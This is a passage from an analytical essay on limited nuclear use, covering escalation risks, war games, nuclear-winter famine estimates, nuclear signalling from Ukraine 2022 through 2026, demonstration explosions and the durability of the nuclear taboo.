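Colby agrees that avoiding all nuclear use is the clearest barrier against catastrophe. But he finds it hard to believe that a first nuclear explosion would make leaders stop caring about the number of dead, the choice of targets or the peace terms on offer. Nobody in a war between nuclear powers wants a full exchange, so both sides would have very strong reasons to hold back. He is right that escalation isn't automatic, but the danger is that both governments could want to stop and still fail.

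Leaders could fail to keep a nuclear war limited because they lose control of their forces. Keeping it limited requires leaders who are alive, can see what is happening and can reach both their own commanders and the enemy. In *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (1981), the Australian scholar Desmond Ball argued that the communications needed for this were among the most vulnerable parts of both superpowers' forces. A nuclear explosion at high altitude can damage electronics over a huge area. An American test in 1962 put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. If leaders have authorised local officers to fire nuclear weapons when contact is lost, damaged communications could lead those officers to fire without any further decision by the leaders.

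They could also misread each other. Bunn points out that some bases, satellites and command posts serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If the United States bombed one to win a conventional battle, the enemy might think its nuclear weapons were the next target. The W76-2 creates a similar problem because it travels on the same type of Trident missile as much more powerful warheads. Russian radar operators who saw one coming could not tell which warhead it carried. Russia would have reason to wait for the explosion, since an all-out attack is unlikely to start with a single missile, but frightened people would find it hard to wait.

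The pressure to fire nuclear weapons before the enemy destroys them can also grow through mutual fear. If each side would rather not fire but would do so if it thought the other was likely to, each side's fear increases the other's, and a false alarm might be enough to lead them to fire. Submarines weaken this pressure because they are hard to find and can retaliate later. The pressure is much stronger for countries with small arsenals in known places. A limited strike that avoided the enemy's nuclear forces would reduce the danger, provided the enemy recognized that those forces were not being attacked.

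Schelling's work also suggests that much of a small nuclear strike's power to coerce comes from the danger that the war will escalate out of control, since the strike itself does little military damage compared with the rest of a major war. If both sides were confident that the war would stay limited, the strike would lose much of that power. Colby's "favorable escalation management" therefore has to leave the enemy afraid of the catastrophe it is supposed to prevent.

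### What people do in war games

Since there has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, governments and researchers have looked for evidence in war games, where officials or experts play the leaders in an invented crisis.

In June 1983 the Pentagon ran Proud Prophet, a secret war game that simulated a conflict between the superpowers. Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, took part through stand-ins, and the players used real American plans. The political scientist Paul Bracken gives the best-known account in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). The American side tried limited nuclear strikes to make the Soviet side accept a ceasefire. The Soviet team saw them as an attack on their country and retaliated massively. In the game, half a billion people died in the first exchanges, and at least as many would have died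 later of radiation and starvation. Bracken thinks the experience made American leaders much more cautious about limited nuclear war.

**The Baltic games.** Late in Obama's presidency, two groups of officials played the same war game, as the journalist Fred Kaplan recounts in *The Bomb* (2020). In the game, Russia invaded a Baltic state, began to lose and fired a low-yield nuclear weapon at NATO forces to make them stop. The first group was made up of deputies to cabinet members and other senior officials. Colin Kahl, an adviser to Vice President Biden, argued that the United States should respond with conventional forces and turn the rest of the world against Russia, and the group agreed.

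Cabinet-level officials then played the game and decided on a nuclear reply, which Defense Secretary Ash Carter had argued was essential. They struggled to find a target. Bombing the Russian army in the Baltics would have killed the people NATO was defending, and bombing Russia might have brought retaliation against the United States. Because they thought they had to use a nuclear weapon somewhere, they settled on Belarus, which in the game had taken no part in the attack. It is hard to see how that strike could have satisfied discrimination, proportionality or necessity.

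In 2024 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and a war-gaming laboratory at MIT published the results of 15 games simulating a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2028. The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the invasion was failing and the Chinese players feared that defeat would endanger Communist Party rule. This is a problem for Colby's strategy, because a successful defence of Taiwan would put China's leaders in that position. A few games ended in nuclear exchanges that would have killed hundreds of millions of people. The American teams that did best combined fighting with diplomacy and gave China a way to stop without humiliation.

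The political scientist Reid Pauly studied declassified American war games from 1958 to 1972 and found that the players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons at all.

All these games share some basic limits. The players know that nobody will die, which might make them more reckless or more willing to experiment than real leaders. The "Soviet" and "Chinese" teams are usually Americans guessing how foreigners would behave. Designers choose the crisis and may steer it towards nuclear use because they want to study it. Much of the record of Proud Prophet is still secret, and Kaplan's account depends largely on interviews.

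Fifteen games are also too few to show how often a real war would escalate, especially since the outcome can depend on the players. The two Baltic groups faced the same situation and made opposite choices. Researchers can now run many more games with AI models as players, but then they learn about the models rather than people. The human games do show that sensible people can find reasons to take each step towards a catastrophe.

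### Climate and famine

Most of the deaths from a large nuclear war could occur in countries that no bomb hit. Burning cities produce soot, and the heat of large fires can carry it into the stratosphere, above the rain that would normally wash it out. There it can block sunlight for years, cooling the ground and shortening growing seasons.

Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues published the most widely cited recent estimates in Nature Food in 2022. They fed several amounts of soot into models of the climate, crops and fisheries, and worked out how many people would have no food two years after the war if countries stopped trading it:

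| War | Weapons used | Soot | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 million tonnes | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| United States and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

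Even a regional war could therefore cause what Bunn calls a "nuclear fall", a milder version of nuclear winter.

The amount of soot is the most disputed part. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war between India and Pakistan with 100 weapons. They found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to remove it, with little effect on the climate. Robock and others replied that the simulation included less flammable material than a dense South Asian city would have. A 2020 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that the outcome depends heavily on how much material there is to burn. In 2025 the US National Academies reported large uncertainties at almost every step, from which targets are chosen to how farmers and markets respond.

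The famine figures also assume that governments stop trading food and adapt very little. Governments might do better than this, or worse while recovering from a nuclear war, so it seems reasonable to treat billions of deaths after a large war as a serious possibility rather than a forecast.

A single explosion over the sea or the desert would not have these effects, because it would set no city on fire. They matter to the case for limited strikes because such a strike might lead to attacks on cities.

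### Weighing a small gain against a large war

Suppose a low-yield strike on an invading army would kill 2,000 civilians but end the war soon enough to save 20,000, a net gain of 18,000 lives. Suppose also that a large nuclear war would kill 50 million people. If *p* is the amount by which the strike raises the chance of such a war, the expected number of additional deaths is *p* × 50 million. The strike saves lives on balance only if

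*p* < 18,000 ÷ 50,000,000 = 0.00036, or 0.036 per cent.

That is about 1 chance in 2,800. If the larger war would kill 2.2 billion people, roughly the total in the larger India-Pakistan scenario, the limit falls to about 1 in 120,000. These figures are only illustrations, but the limit stays low even if they change a great deal. A strike that saved ten times as many people would still have to raise the chance of the 50-million-death war by less than 0.36 percentage points.

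Colby's side can reply, with good reason, that not striking may be dangerous too. A conventional war between nuclear powers can escalate even if no one chooses a limited strike, and the longer it lasts, the more chances it has to do so. A strike that ended the war early could therefore be less risky than not striking.

Suppose that letting the war continue carries a 2 per cent chance of a large nuclear war. A limited strike has a 60 per cent chance of ending the fighting at once. If it fails, the war goes on with the nuclear threshold already crossed, and the chance of a large nuclear war depends on how dangerous that is:

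| Chance of a large war if the strike fails | Overall chance with the strike | Change from not striking | Expected deaths (50 million in a large war) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.2% | −0.8 points | 400,000 fewer |
| 5% | 2% | None | No change |
| 10% | 4% | +2 points | 1,000,000 more |

The 18,000 lives make little difference to the result except in the middle row. The result depends almost entirely on how likely the strike is to end the war and how much more dangerous the war becomes if it doesn't, and nobody knows either number. A leader who is losing has a strong incentive to be optimistic about both.

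The comparison also leaves out other choices, such as negotiating, retreating, sending more conventional forces or accepting a limited defeat. Colby himself says that retreat may sometimes be better. To justify a nuclear strike, a leader would have to show that it was safer than all of these, not just than carrying on as before.

The danger of escalation is lowest when the enemy has no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally, but against such an enemy the necessity principle would rule out nearly every nuclear strike by a country with strong conventional forces. The wars in which the United States, Russia and China would be most tempted to launch a limited strike are mostly wars with each other, where misjudging the risk of escalation would do the most harm.

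## Nuclear threats and signals short of use

The fear that a limited nuclear strike would lead to a larger war is a reason not to launch one. A government can also exploit that fear without launching anything, because an enemy may give way to avoid nuclear war. Strategists call attempts to do this nuclear signalling. Signals include speeches, alerts, exercises, deployments and tests, and could in theory include a nuclear explosion over an uninhabited area.

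### Why some signals are more believable than others

A government that receives a nuclear threat has to judge whether the sender would carry it out. Asking the sender doesn't help, because a leader who was bluffing would give the same answer as one who meant it. Actions that a bluffer would be unlikely to take are better evidence.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its opponent's nuclear threat is serious. A serious leader would make a menacing speech 90 per cent of the time and a bluffer 60 per cent of the time, so a speech should raise the estimate only to about 14 per cent. If the opponent instead does something expensive or dangerous, which a serious leader would do 50 per cent of the time and a bluffer 5 per cent of the time, the estimate should rise to about 53 per cent.

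The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways of making a signal costly. Leaders can spend money or effort they won't get back, for example by moving warheads abroad. Or they can make a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, as Kennedy did before the Cuban missile crisis. Nuclear signals can also be costly because they are dangerous.

| Signal | Cost or risk to the sender | What the receiver has to judge |
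|---|---|---|
| Statement | Little, unless it is a specific public commitment | Whether the speaker controls the weapons and means it |
| Alert | Accidents; the enemy may panic and fire first | Whether the aim is to attack, to protect the weapons or to frighten |
| Exercise | Some money; the enemy may misread it | Whether it is routine training or cover for an attack |
| Deployment abroad | Money; weapons closer to the enemy | Whether the warheads have arrived and who controls them |
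| Test | Money; an explosion could set off a round of tests elsewhere | Whether the purpose is technical or political |
| Demonstration explosion | Retaliation and worldwide condemnation | Whether the next weapon will hit a target |

In *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, Perkovich (2026) sorts nuclear threats and signals by how close they come to use. An allusion reminds people of a country's nuclear weapons without suggesting it is about to use them. A gesture changes the country's forces in a way the enemy is meant to notice. A preparation is a real step towards firing. Perkovich considers an explicit threat credible only if a leader who can order a launch makes it in a desperate situation, with a clear demand and preparations to fire.

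A state that meant to strike would probably hide its preparations to keep the enemy from destroying the weapons first, so publicity is a reason to doubt that a state intends to strike. Days before invading Ukraine, President Putin attended an exercise of Russia's strategic forces that several cameras filmed for the world's media. Perkovich thinks its main purpose was to influence European opinion.

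Some nuclear signals draw no apparent response or arrive late. In 1969 President Nixon secretly put nuclear forces on alert to get the Soviet Union to press North Vietnam for concessions, but neither government seems to have reacted. During a crisis in 1987, a leader of Pakistan's nuclear programme gave an Indian journalist a warning meant for Delhi. It arrived late because the journalist spent weeks seeking a higher price for the interview.

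### The threat that leaves something to chance

A threat of all-out nuclear war against a nuclear-armed enemy is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling proposed "the threat that leaves something to chance" as a solution, since a leader who would never choose nuclear war might still choose to make one more likely.

Thomas Schelling imagined two people chained together at the edge of a cliff, where whoever gives in first loses a prize. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can dance near the edge, and the other may give in rather than risk a fall. Strategists call this tactic brinkmanship. The History News Network explains that a threat to take a 60 per cent chance of falling might be credible where a threat of certain death is not.

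If giving in would do a country harm *c* and nuclear war would do it harm *W*, the country should hold out only while the chance of war is below *c* ÷ *W*. Suppose war would be 200 times as bad as giving in for one side and 50 times as bad for the other. The first should give in once the risk passes 0.5 per cent, and the second once it passes 2 per cent. The side that cares more about the dispute should therefore prevail, but neither side knows the other's limit and both have reason to exaggerate their own.

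Real leaders may not calculate like this. Bunn notes that Kennedy guessed the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis was one in three. By the arithmetic above, accepting that risk made sense only if nuclear war would have been at most three times as bad as giving in. Pauly and McDermott argue in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* that emotions can also bring chance into a crisis, in ways that a theory of rational bargaining doesn't predict. A frightened leader may give way, but an angry or humiliated one may take greater risks. Brinkmanship also works only if the danger is real, so success depends on luck as well as skill.

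### Ukraine, February to September 2022

On 24 February 2022 Putin announced the invasion of Ukraine and warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had "never seen". Three days later he ordered Russia's strategic forces to a higher state of readiness. Perkovich classes this as an allusion with a gesture, because American and allied officials detected no preparations to use nuclear weapons.

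France's foreign minister answered that NATO was a nuclear alliance too. The United States chose to calm things down by keeping its alert level unchanged and postponing a missile test. MacDonald (2022), in *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?*, takes this restraint as some evidence that the taboo is durable. Fear of war would also explain it. The UN General Assembly voted to deplore the Russian alert, and Russian officials soon denied any plan to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine.

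Until September 2022, Russia aimed most of its nuclear warnings at preventing direct military intervention in Ukraine, according to the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP, 2022). NATO did not intervene. But in December 2021, before those warnings began, President Biden had already ruled out sending American troops to fight there. Russia's thousands of nuclear weapons probably deterred him, and it is hard to tell whether the warnings added anything.

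### The alarm of autumn 2022

In September Ukraine routed Russian forces near Kharkiv. On 21 September Putin promised to use "all weapon systems available" to defend Russia's territorial integrity, and added, "This is not a bluff." Nine days later he annexed four Ukrainian regions, so under Russian law Ukraine's advance was now an attack on Russia. Meanwhile, about 30,000 Russian troops risked encirclement at Kherson, on the west bank of the Dnipro.

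American intelligence agencies intercepted conversations in which senior Russian officers discussed when and how to use a tactical nuclear weapon. Putin took no part in them, and American officials disagreed about whether the discussions reflected real intent or routine planning. The agencies told Biden that the chance of nuclear use could reach 50 per cent, or more by some accounts, if things went badly enough for Russia.

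Accounts differ on what "badly enough" meant. Bunn says the condition was a threat to Crimea, while Perkovich says it was a dramatic collapse of Russian lines that put control of Crimea in doubt. *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons* (National Security Desk, 2026), a polemical newsletter, ties the estimate to the encirclement and destruction of the Russian army at Kherson. The difference matters because Ukraine came close to trapping that army but never came close to retaking Crimea. In all three accounts the estimate was conditional, so if the condition had a 20 per cent chance of being met, the overall chance of nuclear use in that scenario was 10 per cent.

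In late October Russian officials claimed that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. The Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, telephoned Western counterparts about the allegation, and Russia's UN ambassador delivered a letter about it. Western governments rejected the claim at once. The Jakarta Post's *Ukraine 2022 the biggest nuclear crisis since Cuba 1962* (2024) reports that it looked like an attempt to prepare the ground for Russian nuclear use.

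On 21 October the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, told Shoigu that if Russia used a nuclear weapon on any scale, the United States would reconsider all the limits it had placed on its role in Ukraine. The CIA director, William Burns, later met the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service and may have warned of direct American military action, according to the Washington Examiner's *Putin’s nuclear brinkmanship and Potemkin’s village*. India and China spoke against nuclear use, and on 16 November the G20 summit in Bali declared that "the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible".

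The danger had passed before the G20 issued its declaration. On 27 October Putin said there was no political or military sense in using nuclear weapons in Ukraine, and on 9 November Russia announced its withdrawal from Kherson. The declaration came too late to explain either decision. President Xi's public statement in early November came between the two, so it could have influenced only the withdrawal. Private messages from China and India may have mattered more, but nobody has published them.

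Kühn (2025) reviewed the main theories of why states don't use nuclear weapons and found that all of them could partly explain Russia's restraint, with deterrence and the taboo standing out. He stresses that there is no verifiable evidence to decide between them. The National Security Desk dismisses the taboo and attributes Russia's restraint to cold calculation: Ukrainian troops were too spread out to make a good target, a strike would have contaminated land that Russia claimed, and NATO might have joined the war. Those were good reasons for restraint, but they don't prove that moral disapproval played no part. Putin also had to weigh China's and India's disapproval, which was partly moral.

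The retreat from Kherson is also a problem for theories of commitment. *Competition in Risk-Taking* (2022) argued that Putin had limited his own options by raising the stakes and mobilising reservists. Yet he abandoned the city six weeks after annexing it.

### Belarus, new missiles and the threats of 2026

In March 2023 Putin announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, and in June he said the first warheads had arrived. Moving them cost money and brought them closer to Poland and Lithuania, but Russia could already reach both countries with missiles from its own territory. The deployment therefore signaled displeasure better than it signaled willingness to fire. As an example of true preparation to fire, Perkovich describes Russian personnel taking warheads out of storage in Belarus, mounting them on missiles and secretly moving the missiles to launch sites.

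In 2024 Russia held tactical nuclear drills with Belarus and, for the first time, announced such drills to its own public. *Why Russia Is Changing Its Nuclear Doctrine Now*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, regards the announcement as normalising dangerous talk. That November, after Biden let Ukraine fire longer-range American missiles into Russia, Putin approved the broader nuclear doctrine. Two days later Russia hit Dnipro with a new nuclear-capable missile, the Oreshnik, carrying conventional warheads. In October 2025 Putin announced a successful test of the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. President Trump appeared unconcerned, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Nuclear Means Come to Front of Putin’s Long-War Strategy*.

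The threats of autumn 2026 concern Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. In late September Russia sent NATO a diplomatic note warning that it was ready to use nuclear weapons if the alliance tried to cut the territory off. On 1 October Putin said that a direct attack on Kaliningrad would "inevitably and immediately" raise the question of using every weapon Russia has. The Straits Times' *World living through a dangerous moment, says Putin* (2026) reports that NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, replied that the alliance was defensive and that nuclear threats were unhelpful.

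This threat is more believable than most earlier ones, because Kaliningrad is undisputed Russian territory and the demand is clear. Russia is also demanding only that NATO refrain from something NATO denies planning, so Russia can claim success if nothing happens. The Russian analyst Dmitry Suslov, in *Валдайские сигналы для победы* (2026) ("Valdai signals for victory"), presents Putin's words as a serious warning and a necessary strengthening of deterrence.

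In mid-November Trump, Putin and Xi signed a declaration that nuclear war cannot be won and should never be fought. Within about a week Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia considered a nuclear strike. He added that Russia weighed all the factors and kept its responses proportionate, according to Sanders (2026) in *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*. On 26 November the Russian diplomat Dmitry Polyansky called NATO exercises a rehearsal for "a direct path to nuclear war", according to Lemon (2026) in *Russian Diplomat Warns Nuclear War ‘Inching Closer’ With NATO*.

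That same week the American envoy Jared Kushner said that Putin had "agreed not to use nuclear weapons" in Ukraine, according to Meduza's *Jared Kushner says Putin has shown ‘restraint’ in Ukraine* (2026). Perkovich also counts reassurance as a way of manipulating fear, and a leader whose officials keep mentioning nuclear war can get credit for not starting one.

### What the threats achieved

Counts of Russia's nuclear threats vary widely. Voice of America counted 135 between February 2022 and December 2024, while Perkovich counts one that was credible, in September and October 2022. In the Peace Research Center Prague's *Chronological tracing of nuclear signalling between Russia and NATO during Ukraine war* (2025), German and Czech researchers coded more than 400 Russian and Western statements and actions up to January 2025. They found that most of the Russian ones played up the danger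 of uncontrolled escalation without making explicit threats, which is close to what Schelling described.

Many critics of the Biden administration think Russia's nuclear threats worked. Schneider, in *How Russian Coercion Diminished Deterrence*, cites Biden's refusal of a Polish offer in March 2022 to help transfer Soviet-era fighters to Ukraine, and his remark that it would mean "World War III". But Biden made that remark about sending planes and tanks with American crews, and Poland gave Ukraine such fighters a year later. Schneider's broader point that the threats worked has more support. Biden wanted to help Ukraine while avoiding a war between Russia and NATO, and *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023) describes these aims as often in tension. His government hesitated for months over tanks, fighters and longer-range missiles.

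The threats seem to have delayed Western weapons without stopping them. *Russia, nuclear threats, and nuclear signaling*, from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University, reaches the same conclusion. How much delay the threats caused is uncertain, because shortages, training and maintenance also held up deliveries. The threats did not get Ukraine to surrender. They also did not prevent Finland and Sweden from joining NATO, Ukraine from invading Russia's Kursk region in 2024, or Ukrainian drones from hitting Russian nuclear-capable bombers in 2025.

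This pattern fits an old distinction between deterring someone from acting and compelling them to change course. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* explain that a deterrent threat can wait like a tripwire, while compelling requires the sender to take the initiative and set a deadline. Russia needed only a deterrent threat to keep NATO troops out of Ukraine. To stop the supply of weapons, it had to persuade governments to abandon a policy they had announced, and each delivery that brought no nuclear response weakened the next warning.

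Podvig emphasises that the threats themselves were limited, because officials who cited Russia's doctrine to calm critics then had trouble threatening anything beyond it. They could not credibly say that the war endangered the state's existence, because Russia could end it by withdrawing its troops. Even Sergey Karaganov, a prominent Russian advocate of striking a NATO country, conceded in 2024 that Russia would first have to explain itself to the "World Majority", meaning mostly non-Western states.

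Podvig's evidence shows that disapproval from countries whose support Russia needed made nuclear threats damaging to Russia. But his conclusion that nuclear weapons proved "essentially unusable" goes too far, since the reported condition for using them in 2022 never arose and Russia has since loosened its nuclear doctrine.

Others see Russia's nuclear threats as little more than coercive bluff. In Newsroom America's *Brookings Analysts Assess Putin's Nuclear Rhetoric* (2026), Steven Pifer, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, observes that the Kremlin doesn't follow through when it raises the prospect of nuclear use in implausible circumstances. Desyatnikov, in *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* (2026), thinks the threats constrained Biden but had lost most of their force by late 2025.

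Most of Russia's nuclear threats so far are well described as bluffs, but they mainly show how Russia behaves when it can tolerate losing, so they are a poor basis for predicting its behaviour in a worse crisis. CSIS's *The Long Shadow* found that Russian officials adjusted their signals at key points in the war, and warned that serious defeats would raise the risk of nuclear use. Stulberg (2026) argues in *Reading Russia's Nuclear Threats* that Russia's setbacks and Ukraine's strikes deep inside the country have since made the threats more credible.

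### Other signals in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought the first large-scale air battle between nuclear-armed states and struck each other with missiles and drones. Trump said afterwards that he had stopped what could have been "a bad nuclear war". Pakistan's military had announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then denied that one had taken place. Perkovich, citing studies by Pakistani and Indian experts, finds that neither side made a credible nuclear threat. India's prime minister nevertheless said that his country would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail".

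American signals have been vague as well. In August 2025, after an online quarrel with Medvedev, Trump said he had ordered two "nuclear submarines" to "appropriate regions", without saying whether they carried nuclear weapons. At the end of October he announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said these would not involve nuclear explosions, but Putin still responded on 5 November by telling his officials to draw up proposals for preparing Russian tests, according to CSIS's *Russia's Latest Nuclear Saber-Rattling*.

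### The demonstration shot

A demonstration shot is a nuclear explosion in a place where it should kill nobody, meant to show that the next one could hit a target. In June 1945 a group of atomic scientists led by James Franck proposed one on a desert or a barren island, but Stimson's committee rejected the idea. In 1967 Israeli officers planned to explode a device on a mountaintop in the Sinai if the war went badly, according to Itzhak Yaakov, who helped draw up the plan. Alexander Haig, the US Secretary of State, said in 1981 that NATO had contingency plans for a demonstration explosion, but the Defense Secretary contradicted him the next day.

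In terms of immediate harm, a demonstration explosion is the easiest use of nuclear weapons to defend. It attacks no civilians, and its expected death toll could be close to zero. States have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests, so one more explosion over an empty sea might seem justified if it ended a war. Even a remote explosion can harm bystanders, though. Fallout from an American test in the Pacific in 1954 sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died, and an explosion at high altitude could disable the satellites of countries that have nothing to do with the war.

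The harder problem is that a demonstration explosion is ambiguous. An enemy who sees a bomb explode over the sea may conclude that its own cities are next, or that the sender didn't dare to hit them. A hesitant leader would be more likely to order a harmless explosion than a deadly one, so the harmlessness that makes a demonstration easier to justify also makes it less convincing. It can still convince an enemy because the sender has broken a restraint that has lasted since 1945 and accepted the condemnation that follows. Much of the signal's force therefore comes from the damage it does to the precedent of non-use, and that damage is the main objection to it.

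If the enemy ignores the demonstration, the state that carried it out has to back down or use a nuclear weapon on people. A leader for whom that use would be wrong can defend the demonstration only as a bluff, and if the bluff fails, the war continues with the nuclear threshold already crossed.

The best case for a demonstration is that it might replace a strike the government would otherwise carry out. That argument was strong in 1945, when the alternative was destroying a city and there was no tradition of non-use to break. The committee objected that the bomb might fail and that there were none to spare, but these were better reasons to delay a demonstration until more bombs were ready than to go straight to Hiroshima. A government today that could still negotiate, retreat or fight on with conventional weapons can't claim that a demonstration would save anyone from a nuclear attack, because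 it could choose not to launch that attack anyway.

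## What a single use would do to the restraint

Even a nuclear explosion that killed nobody would end the record of non-use that has lasted since Nagasaki. Many opponents of nuclear weapons think this is reason enough to reject every exception, because one use would make others more likely. They fear normalisation, where people come to see nuclear threats or use as ordinary options.

### From one use to many

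The argument has four steps:

1. One use shows that a government can fire a nuclear weapon and perhaps gain by it.
2. Other governments come to expect nuclear use in their own wars.
3. Military planners and the public get used to the idea.
4. More states seek nuclear weapons, so more leaders are able to use them.

The effect of a single use depends on what has held states back. If it is only a tradition, any violation ends it by definition, as Tannenwald notes. *If the Nuclear Taboo Gets Broken* (Quester, 2005) compares the nuclear taboo to the taboo on incest, an act people reject without weighing costs and benefits. After a nuclear strike, people might start weighing the costs and benefits of nuclear use. But the taboo on incest survives even though incest happens, so a single strike would not necessarily end the nuclear taboo.

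There is good reason to believe the second step. *The World After* (Fitzpatrick 2009) lists several opponents that attacked nuclear-armed states or their forces, probably because they did not expect a nuclear reply: China in Korea, North Vietnam, Argentina in the Falklands, and Iraq when it fired missiles at Israel in 1991. After a nuclear strike somewhere, such attackers would be more cautious. That would be a benefit, but it would also give nuclear-armed states a reason to rely more on their nuclear weapons.

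The evidence for the third step is mixed. After 1945 the American public and air force largely accepted atomic bombing, and many people expected another nuclear war. A taboo developed instead, which shows that one use doesn't have to lead to another, although the 1945 bombings didn't break an existing taboo.

On the fourth step, Fitzpatrick thinks Hiroshima sped up the Soviet bomb programme, although Stalin would probably have wanted a bomb anyway. He expects a new use to spread nuclear weapons mainly among the user's neighbours and rivals. Sweden and Switzerland, which gave up their weapons programmes around 1970, would probably not restart them. He worries more about the Middle East. If Israel had used nuclear weapons in 1973, he argues, Arab states would have been less likely to go without their own.

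The Republic of Agora (2024) compares the norms against testing, acquiring and using nuclear weapons to dominoes, where one falling could knock over the others. Quester's evidence suggests that the others don't always fall. Only North Korea has joined the nuclear-armed states since India and Pakistan tested weapons openly in 1998, though pessimists might have expected many countries to follow. But a nuclear attack would be a much greater shock than a test, which kills nobody.

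### Why a use might strengthen the taboo

Others predict that a nuclear attack would instead horrify people so much that they would insist on never seeing another. Quester points out that the survivors of 1945 are dying and that test bans have removed a visible reminder of what the weapons do. Pictures of a newly destroyed city would provide such a reminder again. Fitzpatrick expects demands for deep cuts in arsenals, a treaty outlawing nuclear weapons, and a halt to producing the material for them.

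The German political scientist Frank Sauer gives a more theoretical reason for optimism in Hahn, Scouras and colleagues (2020), *Responding to North Korean Nuclear First Use*, the proceedings of a workshop at Johns Hopkins University. Sauer argues that a norm begins to erode when other people find a violation acceptable, not when the violation occurs.

Both reactions would probably happen at once. The attacker's neighbours might want a bomb while voters in Japan and Europe demanded abolition. Quester guessed in 2005 that there was a three in five chance of reaching 2045 without another nuclear attack. He thought the taboo could survive even if one happened, as long as the world made sure the attacker ended up worse off.

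### What would decide the outcome

The effect on the restraint would probably depend most on whether the state that used the weapon gained by it. Other states would be encouraged to follow if it won its war with one bomb and suffered little for it, and discouraged if it lost and its leaders were put on trial.

The victim's identity also matters. Quester thinks a North Korean nuclear attack on Japan would cause more outrage than almost any other, because Japan would be suffering a second time. An attack on an aircraft carrier would shock people less than an attack on a city, and any attack would shock them less if a long conventional war had already killed hundreds of thousands. Fitzpatrick adds that the attacker's identity matters too. People would be unlikely to treat a terrorist's bomb as a precedent, but if one of the five nuclear states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty attacked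 a non-nuclear member, other members might revolt against the treaty.

Fitzpatrick argues that a nuclear strike that killed few people might do the most harm to the taboo, because a restrained and responsible strike would introduce "shades of grey". People would start to ask which nuclear strikes were acceptable, which they would not ask after a strike that burned a city.

Quester sorts possible uses into seven groups and suggests how to respond to each:

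| Kind of use | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| A doubtful case, such as a bomb that scatters nuclear waste | Agree that nobody has broken the taboo |
| A strike with few or no civilian deaths, such as a nuclear interceptor destroying a missile | Redraw the taboo to accept this use and go on condemning others |
| An accident, insubordination, madness or terrorism | Share the technology that keeps weapons under control |
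| A destructive attack that the world accepts | Work out in advance which attacks might get this reaction, because others would copy them |
| A destructive attack by a rogue state that the world punishes | Make sure the attacker gains nothing, which could renew the taboo |
| Two states destroying each other's cities | Stop the war before punishing whoever started it |
| A destructive attack by a state with many weapons left | Draw on Cold War studies of limited nuclear war |

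His advice on strikes with few civilian deaths conflicts with Fitzpatrick's warning and with the history Schelling describes. By about 1960 the smallest nuclear weapons were less powerful than the largest conventional ones, and some planners thought the taboo shouldn't cover them. It did anyway, because "size was no excuse from the curse". Redrawing the line after a small strike would remove the simplicity that has made the line easy to recognise.

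### Answering a nuclear attack

Participants in the Johns Hopkins workshop considered four scenarios in which North Korea was responsible for a nuclear attack. In one, two weapons killed 50,000 soldiers and 10,000 civilians during a new Korean war. In another, terrorists supplied by North Korea killed 10,000 people in Alabama. The group thought the United States would most likely respond to both with conventional weapons. It expected a nuclear reply only when North Korea fired five weapons at Japan, South Korea, Okinawa and Guam. Even then, it thought a conventional invasion with United Nations approval would damage the taboo less than a nuclear reply.

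The political scientist Thomas Doyle argued that nobody can preserve a taboo by doing what it prohibits. A nuclear reply might make North Korea afraid to fire again, but it would also confirm that nuclear weapons are useful. One objection is that the taboo forbids only first use. Sauer doubted that this distinction would matter much after two nuclear attacks, though he called his view speculative. The group could not rule out that the horror of a nuclear reply would restore the taboo.

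Hahn and colleagues warn that the group assumed too easily that conventional attacks would work in time and that the UN would approve them. Sauer thought a non-nuclear response was the most desirable but not the most likely, because the president alone decides.

North Korea would also be relatively easy to punish, because it has few nuclear weapons and few allies. In 1995 the United States said that if anyone attacked a non-nuclear member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty with nuclear weapons, the permanent members of the Security Council would have to act immediately. But if one of them were the attacker, it could veto any action, and fighting it would risk a larger nuclear war. The permanent members are therefore the states most able to escape punishment, and their use of nuclear weapons would do the most damage to the restraint.

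### The bombing of cities

On 1 September 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt asked the countries at war not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed, provided that their enemies did the same. Germany bombed Warsaw that month anyway, but for a time Britain and Germany largely spared each other's cities. Britain even refrained from bombing German warships in dry dock, according to *Compliance with Aerial Bombing Norms* (Wrage, 2004), which attributes the restraint to moral principle, self-interest and the poor quality of the bombers.

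The restraint on bombing cities in the Second World War broke down in stages. In May 1940, after Germany bombed Rotterdam, Britain began attacking industry in the Ruhr. In August German aircraft bombed London, apparently by mistake, and Britain raided Berlin. In September Germany began bombing London night after night. By 1942 British crews were aiming at the centres of cities.

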